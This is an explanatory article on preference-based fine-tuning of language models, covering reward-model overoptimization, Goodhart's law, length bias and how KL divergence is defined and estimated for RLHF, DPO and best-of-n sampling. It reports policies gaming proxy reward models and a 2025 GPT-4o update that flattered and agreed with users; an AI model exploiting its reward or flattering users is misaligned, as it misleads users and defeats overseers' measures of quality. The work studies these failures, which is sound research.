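# Measuring and controlling optimization pressure in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

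## Fine-tuning on preferences, and what "optimization pressure" means

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a large language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices steer the model toward the preferred kind of response. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places preference tuning between instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. All three follow pretraining.

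Helpfulness, tone and clarity have no such checker, so training for them relies on a learned stand-in for human judgement. A model trained too hard against this stand-in starts to give worse answers. The point at which this happens depends on how one measures optimization pressure, and researchers have not settled on a measure.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Most later work modifies a method from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced the InstructGPT models.

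The recipe starts with supervised learning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. A model trained this way is already a usable assistant. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It usually serves as the reference policy, the fixed baseline against which researchers measure all later changes to the model's policy.

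Next come the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs train a reward model, a language model with an altered last layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

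$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the recorded pairs, which makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary.

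The resulting estimate is quite noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors outside the training data.

Researchers commonly fine-tune models on preferences in three ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method in both OpenAI papers, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. This is called online training because each cycle uses fresh responses from the updated policy. PPO restrains the size of each update but sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can move over many updates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on drift from the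 supervised model, with a weight β, expressly to mitigate overoptimization.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For a given reward and a given β, the best policy has a known formula, which can be solved for the reward. The ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's probability can therefore serve as an implicit score. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to that score, so training widens the gap in score between the chosen and the rejected response in each pair. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, which makes the training offline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, group DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions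 to the same gap.

In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change. When n = 1, this is the same as ordinary sampling from the reference policy, and as n increases, the reward model has more influence on which response the user sees.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

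The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximizes. Testing whether a higher proxy reward means better answers requires a second score that is treated as the truth, the gold reward. Human ratings would cost too much to collect at every point of every run, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) simulated them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels to serve as proxies. The paper then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with both models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a divergence called overoptimization.

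A simulated gold reward is also a stand-in for human preferences, but the same pattern appears with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, with enough optimization, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with what people preferred.

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, where marks track knowledge reasonably well until the incentive to score highly is strong enough that students cheat.

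Length is the best-studied weak point of reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO. On the question-answering dataset WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When the researchers compared rewards only among answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain in reward remained, against 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They also tried rewarding length alone, up to a target. A simulated judge preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the supervised model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary PPO. This is evidence of a suspect proxy but doesn't prove overoptimization, because the judge still preferred the longer answers. However, the judge may share the bias toward length, as Singhal and colleagues point out.

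Newer reward models err differently from older ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was the wordier one, but no better than chance when it was the more concise one. A recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork model succeeded 71% and 85% of the time, respectively, so its bias favored concise solutions instead.

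The full rise and fall is still easy to produce. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run on medical questions in which the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72%.

Over-optimization has also occurred in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that praised and agreed with nearly anything users wrote, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* traces the failure to a reward model that was built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and outweighed the other rewards. Before the release, offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though some expert testers said it felt off.

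Optimizing a flawed proxy does not always lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues optimized imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grid mazes, and saw a drop in true reward in 19.3% of experiments. Much depends on the kind of flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is off by a constant does no harm, because it still ranks every response correctly. If the proxy instead equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the analysis by Gao and colleagues implies that each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

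Optimizing against a proxy reward eventually makes responses worse only if the proxy misgrades the responses that optimization favors. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a proxy that reverses the order of the very best responses with one that ranks the top tenth correctly and misgrades all the rest. With the first, results looked acceptable while the policy stayed near the reference model but collapsed as it moved away. With the second, results came close to the best achievable at moderate distances. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy can be optimized against it before quality falls.

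Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, though the curves look alike. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones, by the same measure. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, stresses that an overoptimized model really has improved at the proxy objective, but that objective was not quite the right one. Testing on held-out prompts will expose overfitting, but the proxy reward can rise on those prompts too, so detecting overoptimization requires a second measure of quality. A model can also overfit while its quality improves. The supervised InstructGPT models overfitted after a single pass through their data, judging by held-out loss, yet further passes improved their ratings from people.

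Overfitting and reward exploitation can overlap, because a reward model can overfit its own comparisons and a policy can then exploit the resulting errors. Anthropic tested for this by training two preference models on separate halves of the same data, optimizing a policy against one and scoring it with both. This test catches errors specific to one half, but it would miss a preference for long answers shared by all the labellers, because that would raise both scores. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but overfitting from repeated exposure to the same examples cannot fully explain its failures, since Rafailov and colleagues often saw quality decline before training had completed one pass through the dataset.

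### Control, movement and outcome

Writers often blame these failures on "optimization pressure", but they mean different things by it. Karwowski and colleagues treat it as a setting, $e^{-\alpha}$, where α is the strength of the regularization that holds the policy back. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats it as selection, where keeping a smaller top fraction of candidates by proxy score means more pressure. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), states that overoptimization "happens when optimization pressure increases too much", but this claim can't be tested without a measure of pressure. The common idea is how strongly training or selection pushes a model's outputs toward a higher proxy score.

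It helps to distinguish controls, movement and outcomes. Controls are settings the experimenter chooses in advance, such as the penalty weight β, the number of updates, the sampling temperature, or the n in best-of-n. Movement is how far the trained policy ends up from the reference policy. It is usually measured as KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's over responses sampled from the trained policy, in nats. The outcome is the change in gold reward. The claim that a low β causes overoptimization links a control to an outcome but leaves out the movement between them.

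The scale of the rewards affects how far a policy moves from the reference at a given β. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Two reward models both rank A first, one by a gap of 1 and the other by a gap of 2, and one policy is trained against each with β = 1. The best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so the first policy ends up choosing A 73% of the time and the second 88%. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.11 and 0.33 nats, a threefold difference despite the same β and the same ranking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all rewards by c at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by c.

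Real runs also differ for other reasons. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with the same seven values of β, and the smallest model (1 billion parameters) reached much higher KL than the larger ones. IPO generally ended at lower KL than DPO under the same settings. A lower β also does not reliably move the model further from the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that at a fixed learning rate the KL was largest at an intermediate β, and that runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in KL.

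The effect of lowering β depends on the reward model. In PPO experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering it caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but performance held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one. Even the measured KL does not determine the result. Gao and colleagues observe that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

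The same researchers saw this when they compared PPO with best-of-n. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it through overoptimization. The two methods looked much more similar when compared at equal proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak gold reward. Comparisons at equal β, equal numbers of updates, equal KL and equal proxy reward may rank two methods differently, so a finding that one method overoptimizes more than another is incomplete without specifying which quantity was held equal.

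## KL divergence as the measure of how far a model has moved

Most studies of overoptimization plot KL divergence on the horizontal axis as a measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference model. The value depends on which responses the researchers sampled, how they averaged over them and which model they used as the reference, so 10 nats in two papers may represent quite different amounts of change.

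### The definition, and a small example

For a prompt $x$, a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The difference in brackets is the log-ratio of a whole response $y$, and the sum averages it over responses sampled from the trained policy. The log-ratio is zero for a response that is equally likely under both models, and log 10, or 2.3, for one that training made ten times as likely. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, where one bit is 0.69 nats.

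A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the divergence accordingly as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

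where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $T$ is the length of the response. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given what the trained policy has written so far.

Suppose every response has two tokens, a word (Yes or No) and a punctuation mark (a full stop or an exclamation mark). The reference policy gives each option a probability of one half. Training raises the probability of Yes to 0.8 and, after Yes, raises the probability of the exclamation mark to 0.9. After No, the punctuation probabilities stay at one half. The first token contributes 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats to the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference. The second contributes 0.37 nats after Yes and zero after No. Since the trained policy produces Yes 80% of the time, the total is 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.49 nats.

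### Direction, and the square root

KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and training raises the probability of one from 1% to 50%. KL(trained ‖ reference) is then 1.61 nats, while KL(reference ‖ trained) is 0.64 nats. If training instead cuts a response's probability from 50% to 1%, the two figures swap. The usual direction, with the trained policy first, is therefore large when a policy starts giving responses that the reference almost never gave, and small when it drops responses that the reference gave often. If a policy stopped giving one of two equally common responses, it would be only 0.69 nats from the reference, while the KL in the opposite direction would be infinite.

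The opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ trained), can help estimate forgetting. Lambert's *Regularization* describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which this divergence, measured on prompts from a new task, closely tracked how much a model had forgotten of its earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). Authors don't use "forward" and "reverse" consistently for the two directions. Lambert calls KL(trained ‖ reference) the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(reference ‖ trained).

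Gao and colleagues plot results against the square root of KL because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. For example, shifting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.005 nats. Shifting it by 1, ten times as far, gives 0.5 nats, a hundred times as much. √KL is therefore proportional to the size of a small change. The average reward also changes roughly in proportion to a small change in the policy, so reward should rise in a straight line against √KL. Anthropic researchers saw roughly such a line during RLHF training and took it as a sign that most of the training stayed in the range of small changes (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

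Later theory has qualified this. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the reward gain can grow no faster than √KL if extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference policy as in a normal distribution. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain for the best policy at a given penalty coefficient β:

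$$\text{reward gain} = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.23. The KL divergences in the two directions are 0.11 and 0.12, which also add up to 0.23. When rewards follow a normal distribution, the two divergences are equal and the formula makes the reward gain proportional to √KL. For other distributions this is an approximation, so a bend in a plot of proxy reward against √KL may only reflect the shape of the reward distribution.

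### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the KL of a large language model exactly, because the average runs over every possible response. Researchers instead draw responses from the trained policy and score them under both models. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post whose formulas many training libraries use, compared three quantities to average. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, they are

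$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

For the two-token example, they take these values:

| Response | Trained probability | Reference probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes! | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Yes. | 0.08 | 0.25 | −1.14 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| No! | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| No. | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
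| Average over the trained policy | | | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition, so it is unbiased, meaning its average is the true KL. Single values can be negative, though. Training made three of the four responses less likely, and the policy still writes one of those three 28% of the time. A small sample that happens to contain mostly these responses gives a negative estimate, although the true KL is never negative. k2 is never negative, but it is biased. k3 adds $r - 1$ to k1. This term averages zero over the trained policy's responses, so k3 is still unbiased, and the term is always large enough to keep k3 from being negative.

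Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, individual k1 estimates had a standard deviation of 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL would require about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the gap had almost closed, with standard deviations of 2 times the true KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k2 and k3, but k2 was off by 25%. On this evidence, k3 seemed the best choice.

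The k3 estimator did much worse on a language model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to make the small model GPT-2 write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. Using one response per prompt, k1 estimates averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 estimates averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimates vary so much because the ratio $r$ becomes enormous for negative reviews, which are common under the reference but very rare under the trained policy. A single such review can dominate the average. In exact arithmetic k3 would still be unbiased, and the paper attributes the low average to numerical instability.

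The same paper proposes a better estimator. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but k1 uses only the probability of the token the policy picked. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a classical theorem on reducing variance, uses all of them. It samples responses as before, computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position, and adds these up. In the two-token example, it gives 0.56 nats for every response that starts with Yes and 0.19 for every response that starts with No, whereas k1 ranges from −1.14 to 1.06. The estimator is unbiased, is never negative and never has a higher variance than k1. On the film reviews, it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, and its variance was about half that of k1.

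Calculating KL divergence over the whole vocabulary adds little computation compared with running the model, but storing all the probabilities takes memory. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) gives memory use as the reason for using sampled tokens instead.

Very small KL values are also hard to compute accurately. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that when two models are nearly identical, as they are at the start of training, rounding can erase the differences between their log-probabilities, especially in low-precision number formats. Amos examined only the arithmetic, not its effect on training, but the finding is a reason for caution about reported KL values close to zero.

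### The same estimators as penalties

Training software also uses these formulas to penalize movement away from the reference. An estimator that measures the KL correctly can still produce wrong updates when used as a penalty. The KL depends on the policy through both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. Automatic differentiation, the standard way of computing updates, treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it captures only the effect through the log-ratio.

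Tang and Munos worked out the gradient that each estimator produces when added directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model, whatever the value of β. The gradient of k2 is correct, although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. The gradient of k3 is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ trained). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains short proofs of the same results.

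Even a correct gradient for each token omits the effect of early tokens on the divergence at later ones. In the two-token example, writing Yes leads to another 0.37 nats at the punctuation mark, while writing No adds none. A loss that treats each token separately omits this difference when adjusting the probability of Yes.

These errors matter more as the policy moves further from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that the k3 penalty and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL. The two directions of KL almost agree near the reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress.

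In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of estimator (k1 or k3) and the placement of the KL penalty (in the reward or in the loss) affect training. A penalty in the reward is a plain number subtracted from the response's score, as in InstructGPT. Putting the penalty in the loss became popular with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

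| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased, toward the opposite direction of KL | Stable |

The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable, but k1 in the reward produced better models. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative gains over k3 in the loss were 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). A further experiment suggests that the gradient is responsible, since putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes its gradient correct, also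 outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

An answer checker supplied the rewards in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about overoptimization against a learned reward. They do show that, depending on the code, β = 0.1 may produce a working penalty, no effective penalty, or a penalty on a different quantity.

The preference for k1 in the reward may not extend to standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each group. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a KL term inside the reward alters this scaling and so changes what the method optimizes. Their training runs collapsed with the KL term in the reward, and they recommend adding it after the scaling.

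Noise in the gradient can also hurt. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a k1-style gradient and 18 with the Rao–Blackwellized version, using β between 0.01 and 0.1. When they pooled the models, 76% of those on the reward–KL frontier (the best reward at each level of KL) came from the Rao–Blackwellized runs.

### Why two KL figures may not be comparable

Some papers report KL per response and others per token. A KL of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 1 nat over a 50-token response and 10 nats over a 500-token one. Response length can also change during training. In the WebGPT runs by Singhal and colleagues, it grew from 100 to 230 tokens, which at a constant 0.05 nats per token would by itself raise the KL per response from 5 to 11.5 nats.

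Per-token averages can also differ depending on how they are calculated. Suppose a 10-token response and a 990-token response each have a log-ratio of 5. Averaging within each response first and then across responses, as the GRPO formula does, gives 0.25 nats per token. Dividing the total log-ratio by the number of tokens in the batch, the normalization Shah and colleagues use in their training objective, gives 0.01.

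The reference model also varies. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average as the reference, and some training setups reset the reference at intervals. Adding the KL divergences from each stage does not generally give the divergence from the original model. If two stages each shift a bell curve by one standard deviation in the same direction, each stage's divergence from its own starting point is 0.5 nats, but the final curve's divergence from the original is 2 nats.

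Sampling settings can distort the estimate. k1 and k3 are unbiased only if the responses come from the same distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one library's k3 function, includes this condition. In the two-token example, the trained policy gives Yes a probability of 0.8 for the first token. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely tokens, produces Yes 94% of the time. If the researcher averages the log-ratios of these samples but computes them at the normal temperature of 1, the result is 0.39, which matches neither the trained policy's KL of 0.19 nor the KL of 0.47 for the policy at the lower temperature. Samples from an outdated copy of the policy cause the same kind of error unless the researcher reweights them.

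The KL for best-of-n is usually calculated from a formula in n, not from sampled log-ratios, so a plot of best-of-n against reinforcement learning may compare a calculated KL with an estimated one. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a KL estimate for a randomized variant of best-of-n, based on the candidates' rewards. On average, this estimate exceeds the variant's limiting KL for large n by at most 0.69 nats.

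KL varies from prompt to prompt, and papers report the average, so the result depends on which prompts are used. The Anthropic researchers measured KL on responses sampled during training. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports it at the end of training on a held-out validation set. A policy could easily move further on its training prompts than on new ones, or less far if the new prompts are of a different kind.

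Very different policies can also have the same average KL. Suppose policy A moves 2 nats on every prompt, while policy B moves 20 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest. Both have a mean KL of 2, and the square root of that mean is 1.41 for both. But an average log-ratio of 2 corresponds to responses about 7 times as likely as under the reference, and one of 20 to responses about 500 million times as likely. If the reward on each prompt rose in proportion to √KL, at the same rate for every prompt, B would gain less than a third as much as A, because its √KL averages only 0.45 across prompts. And if the reward model misgrades only responses far from the reference, B could be overoptimized on a tenth of its prompts while A is overoptimized on none. A histogram of KL by prompt would show the difference.

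For a KL axis to be readable, a paper must state:

- the direction, written out as KL(trained ‖ reference) or KL(reference ‖ trained), the unit, and whether the axis shows KL or its square root
- the exact checkpoint that serves as the reference, and whether it changes during training
- whether the figure is per response or per token, how the average over tokens works, and the mean response length
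- the prompts, whether the policy trained on them, and how widely KL varies among them
- the sampling temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the log-probabilities use the same settings
- the estimator, the number of samples and the resulting error, separately from the formula and placement of any KL penalty used in training

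## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against a simulated judge

Overoptimization is easiest to study with best-of-n sampling, because one number, n, sets the optimization pressure. The method doesn't update the model, so there is no learning rate or penalty to choose, and a formula gives the KL divergence from n alone, at least approximately. Reinforcement learning requires these choices and has no such formula. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold reward under both methods, and much later work on overoptimization builds on those curves.

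### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Suppose the proxy scores are continuous, so that no two candidates ever tie. Rank each possible response to a prompt by the share u of the reference policy's responses that score below it. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout. Best-of-n keeps the highest of n draws. That draw lies below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$. The log-ratio of the two densities is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ over the kept responses is $-1/n$. This gives

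$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | KL (nats) | √KL | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), the probability that the proxy scores the kept response above one fresh response from the reference policy. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, and n of them are in the best-of-n sample. This win rate is already close to 1 at n = 64, although the KL divergence more than triples from n = 64 to n = 60,000.

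Best-of-n depends only on the order of the candidates' proxy scores, so doubling every score has no effect on it. In the earlier example with a fixed β, the same doubling tripled the KL.

OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (Hilton and Gao, 2022) explains the formula informally. Sampling only from the top 1/n of responses would give a KL divergence of exactly log n nats. Best-of-n is similar but slightly less strict, so its divergence is up to one nat lower. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, which limits the method. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach that point. When n is small, best-of-n competes well with reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, best-of-64 beat the reinforcement learning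 policy, perhaps partly because 64 attempts allowed the model to visit many more websites.

Measuring the gold reward at large n would take a great deal of compute if every measurement needed fresh samples. The post describes an estimator that needs fewer samples, which Gao and colleagues also used. Researchers draw N responses once, sort them by proxy score, and average the gold score of the top-ranked response over every subset of size n. The response ranked i-th from the bottom is the top-ranked one when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so its gold score gets the weight $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. With four responses and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same N responses can be used for every n up to N. However, this makes the errors at different points on the curve correlated, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it would be with independent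 samples.

### When the formula overstates the KL

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. The derivation above assumes that the reference policy almost never produces the same response twice, which can be false for prompts with only a few likely answers.

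The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ can overstate the KL divergence of a best-of-n policy from its reference model. In one counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and the reward prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability $1/2^n$. As n grows, the policy approaches always returning 1, so its KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. At n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 60,000, the true KL is 0.69 nats and the formula gives 10.

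If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. It fails badly once n is large enough for the best response to appear repeatedly among the samples. If that response has a probability of 1%, the KL levels off at log 100 = 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 8.2 at n = 10,000. Beirami and colleagues also tested prompts on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma. For questions with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, the formula was already very inaccurate at n = 20.

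They propose an estimate that uses ε, the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n selected:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the two-output example with n = 4, the new estimator gives 0.50, much closer to the true KL of 0.46. It never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials but has not been proved.

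Published plots that use the formula therefore, if anything, overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n, and its true reward–KL tradeoff is at least as good as they show. The error should be tiny for answers of several hundred words, because each exact wording is extremely improbable, but it could matter for short answers at very large n.

The same paper compares best-of-n with sampling until a response scores above a threshold. If the threshold admits the top quarter of responses, this rule gives a KL divergence from the reference of log 4 = 1.39 nats, wins 87.5% of comparisons with the reference and needs four draws on average. Best-of-10 gives almost the same KL divergence, 1.40 nats, and wins up to 90.9% of comparisons, but needs ten draws.

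### Softer selection

Ordinary best-of-n offers only coarse control, since it always takes the top-scoring candidate and n must be a whole number. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature λ. The method draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\lambda}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy score. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. A very large λ makes the method pick almost uniformly at random, which is nearly the same as sampling from the reference policy.

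As the number of candidates grows, soft best-of-n approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which weights each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, with λ in place of β. It can therefore approximate the result of ideal penalized training without any training. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from soft best-of-n is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$. With 100 candidates, this bound is 0.014 nats at λ = 0.5, but 55 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. Ordinary best-of-n can miss the best tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. In an example with three possible responses, whose probabilities were 75%, 20% and 5% and whose rewards were 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, it stayed clearly below the reward–KL frontier until n reached about 50, while the soft version stayed close to the frontier.

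The temperature also caps how far the policy can move. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that for rewards between 0 and R,

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}}.$$

As n grows, the right-hand side levels off at R/λ. With R = 1 and λ = 0.5, the KL stays below 2 nats for any number of candidates, whereas ordinary best-of-n can reach 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

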